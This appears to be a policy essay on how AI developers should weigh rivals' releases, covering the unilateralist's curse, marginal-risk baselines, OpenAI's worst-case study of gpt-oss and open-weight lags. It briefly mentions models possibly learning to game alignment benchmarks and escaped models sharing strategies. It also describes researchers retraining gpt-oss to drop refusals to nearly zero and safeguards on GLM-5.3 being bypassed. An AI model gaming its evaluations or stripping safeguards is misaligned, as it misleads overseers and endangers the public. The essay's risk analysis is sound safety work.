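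The model also assumes that each developer's errors are independent, and in AI they often aren't. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to keep testing both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, as Stan reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). A common tester can usefully compare rival models by the same method, but if that method misses a danger in one company's model, it may miss the same danger in another's. Shared benchmarks have the same drawback. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks they report. If all errors were shared, nine assessments would be wrong 30% of the time, as often as one. The error rate of real assessments falls somewhere between that and the 10% in the table.

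In the model, developers can only release or withhold, so a barely convinced developer looks the same as a certain one. A real developer can release an AI model to ten partners or to the whole world, and that choice reveals something about its confidence. Some economists concluded that herds disappear when choices are graded like this, but Chari and Kehoe (2002) argue in *On the Robustness of Herds* that herds return when people can also choose when to act. AI developers choose both how widely to release and when.

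The assumption that both mistakes are equally bad is most clearly wrong when the possible harm is catastrophic. Suppose every developer insists on being 90% sure that a model is safe before releasing it. One good test result makes a developer only 70% sure, so the first developer withholds its model regardless of its test result. The second learns nothing from that decision and also withholds, as does every developer after it. A decision to withhold can therefore carry as little information as a decision to release. Pooling evidence helps cautious developers at least as much as hasty ones. If three developers with good results shared them, they would be 93% sure and could all release.

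Finally, the model fixes the order of decisions in advance. Bikhchandani and colleagues think that in practice the best-informed person will tend to go first, because they have the least to gain by waiting. Among AI developers, the first to release could just as easily be the one most optimistic about the risks. Its decision would then be a biased sample of what the industry believes.

### The unilateralist's curse

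Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, so the most optimistic person decides. Even if they all care only about the common good and underestimate a step's value as often as they overestimate it, harmful steps will happen too often, because a step goes ahead whenever even one person badly overestimates its value.

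If each of N developers has an independent chance p of wrongly judging a harmful release to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five developers and a 10% chance of error, that is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. The chance of a harmful release is then several times any one developer's chance of error, even though no developer has become less careful.

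The same thing happens at auctions, where it is called the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) writes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may well have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, is an example outside commerce. In 1859 he imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting, which many others could have done but hadn't. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

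The curse applies most fully to open weights, since one developer can give everyone the model by publishing it, even if all the others refuse. It is weaker for hosted models, because each company's release mainly adds its own users and risk, and the company can reverse it. Bostrom and colleagues still expect a milder form of the problem for reversible steps, because harm may occur before anyone notices it. If all five developers used the same flawed test, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 41% back to 10%, but in those cases all five would release together.

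Bostrom and colleagues propose three ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. The simplest is for everyone to share data and reasoning before deciding. This can be slow, people may still disagree afterwards, and some information is dangerous to share, such as a detailed account of a model's help with a pathogen.

A second remedy requires no communication between developers. Just as sensible bidders at an auction lower their bids to allow for the winner's curse, a developer can assess a release as if everyone else in its position had judged it harmful, since only then does its own decision determine whether the release happens. Bostrom and colleagues work out how much caution this requires in a simple case, where both the true value of the step and the errors in judging it typically vary by about one unit around zero. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two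 people able to act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. Few developers could do this calculation for a real model, but the more companies could make the same release, the better it should look before any of them goes ahead.

The third remedy is to defer to the group in action while keeping one's own opinion. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias. Better options are to follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or act only if one expects a majority to approve. The paper's best precedent is from 1974, when American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

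All three remedies serve what Bostrom and colleagues call the principle of conformity. Someone acting for the common good in such a situation should reduce their likelihood of "unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" until the group's bias disappears. "Spoiling" covers the reverse case, in which a plan needs everyone's agreement and the most pessimistic member can block it. If an agreement to test models before release takes effect only when every developer signs, a developer that alone refuses to sign should doubt its judgement as much as one that alone releases a model.

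### Heeding restraint

The principle of conformity does not mean that a developer should release whenever a rival has. A developer that keeps its own model private does not stop the public from using the models others have released. And the first release is poor evidence that release is safe, as the five-developer example shows.

Suppose a model's release is equally likely to be harmless or harmful, and each of five developers judges correctly 90% of the time in either case. If a developer picked at random judges release harmless, there is a 90% chance that it is. If we know only that at least one of the five has released, the chance is 71%, because at least one of five developers would often misjudge a harmful model and release it. If the other four have examined the question independently and held back, the chance that release is harmless falls to about 1 in 730. A developer that copies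 the one release in that situation is following one judgement over four that together provide stronger evidence.

The same arithmetic can favour release. If four of the five companies independently judged release to be harmless and only one held back, the odds would be 729 to 1 that release is harmless, and the company that held back should reconsider. An industry practice built on separate judgements therefore deserves weight. But if four companies have doubts and copy the first release anyway, outsiders see five releases and cannot tell that four of the companies had doubts.

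The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action doesn't need discouraging, and observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar objection themselves. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that the curse may once have done some good by offsetting people's strong deference to authority.

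That last reply makes the case for conformity stronger in AI than in many fields. The first company to release a new capability gains customers and attention, so commercial pressure, like the curse, usually pushes towards release. But the make-up of the group is a serious problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to take a step may be skewed, because people who thought it a bad idea never acquired the ability. Frontier developers chose to build frontier models, so even an honest majority of them may favour release more than the people who would bear the harm do.

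### Using a rival's release in a decision

A developer can protect itself from herding by finishing its own assessment and writing down the verdict before it considers what rivals have done. Banerjee found that people who did not yet know the order in which they would choose might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. A company can impose that rule on its own safety staff without anyone else's agreement.

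The developer should then exchange evaluations with its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a standing arrangement in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Under the proposed terms, as summarised in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, a legally binding agreement would have each company test the other's commercial models without keeping the other's data. Such tests would show how well a rival's record transfers, but unreleased models were excluded, so the results would come too late to warn the rival before its launch.

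Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could let developers decide some questions jointly, as the microbiologists did, although the companies setting the standards would also profit from release.

The developer should ask any rival that has not released a comparable model why it hasn't. If the rival's tests found something alarming, that deserves a great deal of weight, even when the rival can't share the details. The absence of a release is not evidence about safety if the rival lacks computing capacity, has no comparable model, or is waiting to see what others do.

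Several releases may rest on only a few independent assessments. In a hypothetical example, four companies have opened comparable models to the public. The first tested its model for three months, and the second ran different tests of its own and published them. The third cited the first two, and the fourth hired the first company's outside tester to repeat the same tests. These releases give another developer two independent assessments, plus a little more evidence from the repeated tests. The developer should consider only that evidence, and check how well it applies to its own model, safeguards, users and form of release. If it can't find out how a rival decided, it should assume the rival was imitating others until it learns otherwise.

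## Measuring the risk that one's own release adds

Besides giving evidence about safety, other developers' releases change what people can already do. If anyone can download a model with detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, a second model with the same knowledge may add little danger. To find out how much it adds, a developer compares the world with its release to the world without it, holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. (Rivals may react to the release, but that needs a separate estimate.)

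Suppose people with AI tools would carry out nine serious attacks a year if a developer withheld its model and ten if it released the model. The absolute risk after the release is ten attacks a year, and the marginal risk is the one attack that the release adds. Marginal risk is generally easier to measure, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Nobody has good statistics on catastrophes that have rarely or never happened, but a developer can test whether its model gives better laboratory advice than the models people already use.

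### Choosing a baseline

The size of the marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. The table continues the invented example by comparing one release against four baselines. After the release, the world can expect ten attacks a year.

| Baseline | Attacks a year under the baseline | Attacks the release appears to add |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, only human skill, books and web search | 2 | 8 |
| The AI models of 2023 | 3 | 7 |
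| Everything up to the developer's own last model | 8 | 2 |
| Everything up to a competitor's newest model | 9 | 1 |

Only the last row isolates what this release would change. The first two rows mostly measure how much AI as a whole has increased the danger to the world, and they attribute all of that increase to one company. They are still useful because someone has to track the total risk.

Companies have chosen different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that in mid-2025 Anthropic first assessed a model against a fixed 2023 baseline, before accounting for safeguards. Meta counted only "net new" outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models. Microsoft also compared its models with the open-weight models available at the time. Anthropic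 and Meta could therefore have found the same abilities in identical models and reported very different risks.

A baseline that includes existing AI rises with every release. Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) warns that each model may then look incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose developers accept any release that raises the existing risk by no more than 10%. If each release adds the full 10%, the risk is 2.6 times its starting level after ten releases and 6.7 times after twenty, although every developer kept to the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" for a developer to justify each open-weight release by comparing it with the last one.

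Other industries also use relative standards, but stricter ones. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. That principle keeps risk per system from rising, whereas a rule that tolerates small increases lets it grow. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries use preset criteria and a stable baseline to judge the risk that remains after safeguards.

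The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that it ignores changes in the threat unrelated to AI. These are good reasons to add a second baseline, but not to drop the fixed one. A developer can report the marginal risk against what is available today and the total risk against a fixed year. Alaga and Chen ask developers at least to say which kind of baseline they use, to disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and to prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

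The same difficulty affects proposals to match scrutiny to marginal risk. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open-weight models that exceed the best closed models, standardised tests for those level with them, and lighter treatment for those well below them. This directs effort to the releases that add the most risk. But as closed models improve, a model well below the frontier can be more dangerous than the frontier models of two years earlier, so the scheme also needs a fixed capability threshold.

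### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

The best-known method for assessing marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wrote it for open-weight models, but most of it applies to hosted ones too. For each kind of misuse, the assessor should:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
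2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences, including ones that use AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though their findings could still be correct. A study might find, for instance, that an open model gives accurate information about pandemic pathogens but not check whether a web search gives the same information.

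They then applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. The first was making sexual images of real people without their consent. This risk was already serious, since people had long used Photoshop for this and one automated service on Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. Open image models increased the risk considerably because users could train them to depict a particular person, non-experts could use the trained models, and many of the models ran on a laptop. Defences looked weak, and there were documented victims.

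In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. Attackers already had automated tools, nobody was known to have successfully misused an open model in this way, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions look much weaker now. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in 2026 because of its hacking ability, and Zhang cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought AI might favour attackers, at least in the short term. Readers can see why the earlier judgement no longer holds because Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumptions.

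Even a complete assessment of this kind isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps do not weigh the risk against the benefits, account for what society loses if a developer withholds the model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### When a similar model is already public

A rival may already have released an equally capable model without safeguards. According to Williams and colleagues, releasing another such model adds no further harm from deliberate misuse only if would-be misusers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both.

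Williams and colleagues doubt that misusers always know which model would help them most. Information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and a terrorist may simply use the best-known chatbot. They think switching models is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a hosted service to an open-weight model can take hardware and technical skill. They also think a second model would probably give misusers some extra help, because models have different strengths. A misuser can split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, put the hard ones to a capable model with strong safeguards, and have a weaker model without safeguards do the rest.

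For example, suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and 1% of those who use one without safeguards succeed, while nobody succeeds otherwise. If only 300 of them know about a rival's model without safeguards and can run it, the expected number of successes is 3. If a second developer releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and 900 of the 1,000 can now use at least one of the two, the expected number rises to 9. The second model triples the expected harm, even though it is no more capable than the first, because it reaches 600 people whom the first did not.

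The total would be higher if misusers gained from combining the two models. If 200 of the 900 used both and this doubled their chance of success to 2%, it would be 11. If the second developer kept its safeguards and they stopped nine out of ten of the 600 new misusers, the total would be only 3.6. Releasing without safeguards would add no risk, and the safeguards would be pointless, only if all 900 could already use the rival's model and gained nothing from a second.

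A developer that relies on this argument also has to be right about the rival's model. Williams and colleagues point out that the developer may overestimate the rival's capabilities or underestimate its safeguards. Either error makes the developer's own release appear to add less risk than it does.

### Accidents and loss of control

The argument from a rival's release is much weaker for accidents, because accidents increase with the number of people exposed. Suppose a poorly guarded chatbot gives health advice that seriously harms one user in a million. A rival with 100 million users then causes 100 cases. If a second company opens an equally careless service and attracts 50 million people who weren't using the rival's, the total rises to 150. Customers who switch from the rival do not increase the total, and they reduce it if the new service is safer. The developer therefore has to estimate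 how many of its users would be new to this kind of AI, or would use it more.

A rival's model is almost no justification for releasing one's own when the danger is that people lose control of an AI system. If two models each carry an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in this way, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The second model adds 0.99 percentage points, almost the full point it would add if the first did not exist. Ten such models would bring the total to 9.6%. The total would be lower if the models shared a flaw and tended to fail together. But Williams and colleagues warn that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies, which would make them harder to control.

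Some critics reject the use of marginal risk altogether. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* calls it an excuse for building dangerous systems and compares AI developers to a laboratory whose security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Pointing to other laboratories' poor security would not be a good defence of its own. In the discussion of the post, one participant suggested that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another disagreed, using an example of three developers that each pose an independent risk of 80%.

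The arithmetic supports the objection. If three developers' releases each carry an independent 80% chance of causing disaster, the total risk is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If one developer stops, the total falls only to 96%, so its marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. Each developer can truthfully report that its own release adds little risk, even though disaster is almost certain and all three could prevent it by stopping together. Marginal risk is most misleading when the total risk is greatest. When the risks are small, dividing the total equally is roughly right. With three developers at 1% each, the total is 2.97%, and each one's marginal risk is about a third of that.

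Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some legal systems still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they all helped cause. Marginal risk measures what a developer can change by acting alone, which matters for its decision, but not the developer's share of the blame.

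### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most detailed public attempt to measure marginal risk before a release concerns gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published as open weights on 5 August 2025 together with a smaller version. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could train the model to reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, which is a test of absolute danger. It also assesses marginal risk by comparing the model with other open models to see whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

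Attackers can retrain an open-weight model, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retrained one as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker was a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero without damage to its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and another to be as good as possible at hacking.

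The table compares the biology version's scores on four main tests with those of human experts, the three leading open models at the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking), and o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High.

| Test | Expert score | Against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on making biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
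| Practical knowledge rarely written down | 80% | Below | About level | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

Wallace and colleagues report that their version scored one point above o3 on practical knowledge, while Zhang reports a result 1.2 points below o3. OpenAI's model card also shows o3 ahead, but it covers the final model, and Wallace and colleagues tested a slightly earlier one. A gap of about a point is too small to matter here. In four further tests run with SecureBio, the trained versions scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

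The hacking version improved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 competition-style security puzzles, in which the player breaks into a program to find a hidden code. On professional-level puzzles it still scored 3 points below o3. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws but would probably expose an attacker on a live system. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from poor planning, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches, and more training on hacking did little to fix them.

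OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either area, even after this training. OpenAI also found that on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the specially trained version. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might slightly increase biological risk, and OpenAI published the weights.

The comparison had errors in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same hostile training or the same tools, so they underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined group might get more out of the model than they did. Most of their tests measured harmless laboratory skills as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and some scores were uncertain by several percentage points, more than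 many of the gaps between models.

The baseline changed while OpenAI was measuring the marginal risk of gpt-oss. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the specially trained version of gpt-oss generally did better. When Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. Its marginal risk had fallen within weeks, though the model itself was no less dangerous. OpenAI was right to include the new models, since attackers could use them too, but updating the baseline in this way also produces the drift that Alaga and Chen describe.

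### What critics found missing

METR (2025), SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Their suggestions led OpenAI to add training data on faulty laboratory procedures and a new test of the same skill, so the review improved the evidence before the release decision was made. But OpenAI had limited METR to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

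METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much better the model would have had to perform for OpenAI to withhold it. OpenAI also never defined a "significant" advance for the marginal test. The result on unpublished laboratory procedures was clearly better than that of any open model tested, but OpenAI decided this was not enough to change its overall conclusion.

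The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thought it was right to combine an absolute limit with a marginal one, provided that different results would have stopped the release. He worried that the process "can then repeat", with each developer releasing a slightly better model than the last. He also reported that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have had High capability, but believed that releasing it made the world safer on balance.

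Mowshowitz noticed that test scores leave out how easy a model is to run. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion and fits on a single specialised processor. If two models have the same score, more people can run the smaller one, just as the second model in the worked example reached 600 new misusers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use could matter, but they did not measure it. Others have since confirmed one of their main assumptions, that users would remove the safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release.

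The assessment also omitted how gpt-oss might speed up the development of later models, since it measured only what misusers could do with this one. Other companies can train their own models on its output, a technique called distillation, and can study it to learn about OpenAI's methods. Mowshowitz considered this help to Chinese competitors the main practical harm of the release, and thought the release a huge mistake for that reason. Although his forecast of the effects was a guess and Chinese developers already had strong open models, he identified a real limit of the assessment.

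### How far open models have advanced since

The comparison soon went out of date. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests and would have won a gold medal at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 outperformed every other model at searching and browsing the web on its own. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open models were six months to a year behind closed ones.

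Hacking ability has changed the most. In August 2025, no model in OpenAI's comparison could complete a simulated network attack unaided. A year later, GLM-5.3 was good enough at hacking for Z.ai to delay publishing its weights. Publishing a model equal to gpt-oss would now add very little risk, because people can already download much stronger ones. A developer publishing a model near the current frontier could learn from OpenAI's method, but would have to rerun the tests and could well get a different result.

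Wallace and colleagues expected this. They warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued, and that a series of releases could bring open models there in small steps. They therefore advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. A company that publishes weights also has to require its model to fall well short of the danger threshold at release, to allow for later improvements in training methods and tools.

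## When someone else would release it anyway

A marginal-risk estimate holds rivals' behaviour fixed, but rivals are usually training similar models of their own. A developer that withholds a dangerous capability may only be leaving it for somebody else to release. The replaceability argument concludes that the developer might as well go ahead:

1. If this developer withholds its model, another developer will soon release one that can do the same things.
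2. The other model will do about as much harm as this one would have done.
3. Withholding therefore prevents almost no harm, and it gives up the benefits of a release.
4. A developer should choose whatever leads to the better outcome, so it should release.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued that restricting one company's model achieves little if anyone can download something nearly as good.

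In a stronger version of the argument, the replacement would be worse. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses this version to justify building frontier AI at all. "If powerful AI is coming regardless", the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to others, and it argues against a unilateral pause on similar grounds.

To test the argument, a developer has to estimate its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if it releases and what would happen if it did not, counting how others respond. This impact has four parts:

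- **Timing:** the number of months by which the capability reaches people sooner.
- **Help to imitators:** what other developers learn or copy from the release.
- **Pressure:** how far rivals cut their own testing short in order to catch up.
- **Example:** what other developers come to regard as acceptable.

The replaceability argument considers only timing, and it often puts the word "soon" where an estimate should be.

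### What six months are worth

Suppose a developer's model can break into a common type of industrial controller, and a rival will release an equally capable model to the public in six months. Once attackers have either model, they do 2 units of harm a month until defenders have repaired the controllers. The table shows the total harm from three choices, depending on how much the model helps the defenders, who would need 12 months to make the repairs without it.

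| Choice | Model doesn't help with repairs | Model makes repairs a third faster | Repairs can't start without the model and take 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open it to everyone now | 24 | 18 | 24 |
| Keep it internal | 12 | 9 | 24 |
| Give it to defenders only | 12 | 6 | 12 |

In the middle column, defenders who have the model from the start finish in nine months. Attackers who also have it from the start do 18 units of harm in that time. If attackers have to wait for the rival's model, they have it for only the last three months and do 6 units. If the developer keeps its model internal, defenders are halfway through when the rival's model arrives and need another four and a half months, during which attackers do 9 units.

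In every column, releasing the model openly now does 12 units more harm than giving it to defenders alone. The repairs finish on the same day either way, so the whole difference comes from attackers having the model for six extra months, at 2 units of harm a month. The difference would be smaller if the defenders could finish in less than six months, and it would almost vanish if the rival were launching next week.

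Keeping the model internal works less well. In the last column it only postpones the harm, so the replaceability argument holds there for secrecy, but not for the defenders' head start, which halves the harm even though the rival releases on schedule. The developer still has to weigh the 12 units against six months of benefits to everyone else who would have used the model.

Anthropic describes a real case much like this one. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after announcing that model, Anthropic reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had similar skills, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic is judging its own decision here, and some of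 the vulnerabilities that defenders found may not have been repaired.

A repair can also help attackers if they study it before users install it. In a test included in Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases at about $1,000 each. A head start therefore helps defenders most when they can also distribute their repairs before attackers get a comparable model.

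### How long a lead lasts

The best historical study, Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022), traced how GPT-3 and eight similar language models spread. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but didn't publish it for another year. It took 23 months from OpenAI's description for a developer to share the weights of a model as good as GPT-3. Meta did so with OPT-175B, but researchers had to apply for the weights.

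The length of GPT-3's lead depended heavily on whether a rival had to offer hosted access to an equally capable model or publish the weights of one. A developer considering a hosted service should ask when the next hosted model of equal ability will arrive, and one considering publishing weights should ask the same about the next open-weight model. The claim that someone else will release it anyway is often true of hosted access long before it is true of weights.

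The main obstacle for imitators in 2020 was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of expertise. That cost fell quickly. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B.

Leads over open-weight models are much shorter now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first publicly available closed model to have matched each major open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at launch and Llama 3.1 405B was 71, so lags of a few months are not new.

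The lag in hacking ability is longer. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute tested models on 70 short security tasks and on attacks against simulated networks, including a 32-step intrusion that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

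Uren wrote in June, when the strongest open-weight model that AISI tested matched closed models from the previous November to February. Mythos Preview, announced in April, was much more capable than those. Open-weight models were catching up, and by late September Anthropic thought one had. But in June defenders still had some of their lead and could use it.

The choice of measure greatly affects a release decision. In the controller example, opening the model now would cause about 6 units of harm if the lag is 93 days, but 12 to 14 using Barry's estimate for hacking. The second figure is the relevant one because the harm comes from hacking. The type of test also affects the measured gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones, possibly because developers can train towards tests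 they can see.

These studies measure the lag from a closed model's public release. A developer decides whether to release a model earlier, while it is still private, so its lead over open-weight models may be longer than the published figures. But its lead over other closed developers may be close to zero. In the same month, two rival companies' models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded.

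### How a release changes what rivals do

All these lags come from a period when the leading developers were releasing their models. If followers learn from those releases, they would take longer to catch up with a leader that held back. In that case, releases shorten the lags that people cite to justify releasing.

GPT-3's history supports this suspicion. Cottier found that publicity about the model's abilities did more than anything else to speed up the development of similar models. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power they needed, and mainly lacked the knowledge that such a large language model would be so useful. His best guess was that without the published papers, nobody else would have discovered a model with GPT-3's abilities, or the scaling laws behind it, for another six months, though his estimate ranged from one month to 18.

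Publishing technical details helped imitators less. Cottier estimated that knowing GPT-3's training settings saved an imitator about 8% of the computing cost. A developer that announces it is withholding a model may therefore still help rivals, simply by revealing that the capability is within reach.

Today the dispute is mostly about distillation (training on a rival's output). Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against it in 2026, and Chinese developers then released no notable flagship model for about two months. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that some observers took this gap as proof that open models had depended on copying. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on 24 October, and 佘 considers it a direct counterexample. Its maker, Moonshot AI, had credited the previous version's gains to its own new architecture.

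Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro partly on answers it had collected before the defences improved, which weakens the counterexample. Still, a company that kept pace under tighter restrictions probably didn't make all its progress by copying. A developer should expect its release to help imitators somewhat, and more if it publishes the weights or shows the model's full reasoning.

Pressure on rivals is harder to measure. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, compares a field of a few developers who trust one another to be cautious with one in which 20 developers are within three months of the leader. In the crowded field, each developer has more reason to cut back on safety. As some do, the average level of care falls, which gives the others more reason to cut back too.

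Anthropic held back its first chatbot, Claude, to avoid starting such a race. *Inside Anthropic* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that the company finished training Claude in the summer of 2022. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided against releasing it, and Anthropic continued testing it internally. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a similar product, and set off the investment boom and the race that Amodei had wanted to avoid. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, according to NDTV.

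Amodei repeated the story on a podcast in February 2026. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he calls the decision "very commercially expensive" and says he feared an arms race that would leave too little time for safety work. The dates are consistent, but the stated motive comes from Amodei, who benefits from Anthropic's reputation for caution. In his 2024 interview, he also said he was worried about the model's consequences, so avoiding a race may have been only part of the reason.

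The episode fits the first premise of the replaceability argument well, since another developer released a similar product within months. But it does not show that holding back was pointless. If Anthropic had launched in the summer, the race might have begun three months earlier, and those months had some value even if nobody can say how much. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had been right but that the matter was "not totally clear-cut".

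The decision probably had little influence on rivals as an example before ChatGPT appeared. A developer's restraint can influence others only if they know about it and understand the reasons, but publicity about a powerful unreleased model can also encourage them to build one. A developer can reduce that conflict by explaining the tests that led it to hold back without revealing how it achieved the capability.

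### Whether making no difference is an excuse

Suppose the evidence does show that a release would change nothing. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether that makes it acceptable.

Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) describes George, a chemist in poor health who has small children and can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only outcomes matter, George should accept, because he would support his family and slow the research down. Williams thought this reasoning left out George's integrity. He argued that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and that George's deepest convictions shouldn't be treated as just one preference to weigh against everyone else's.

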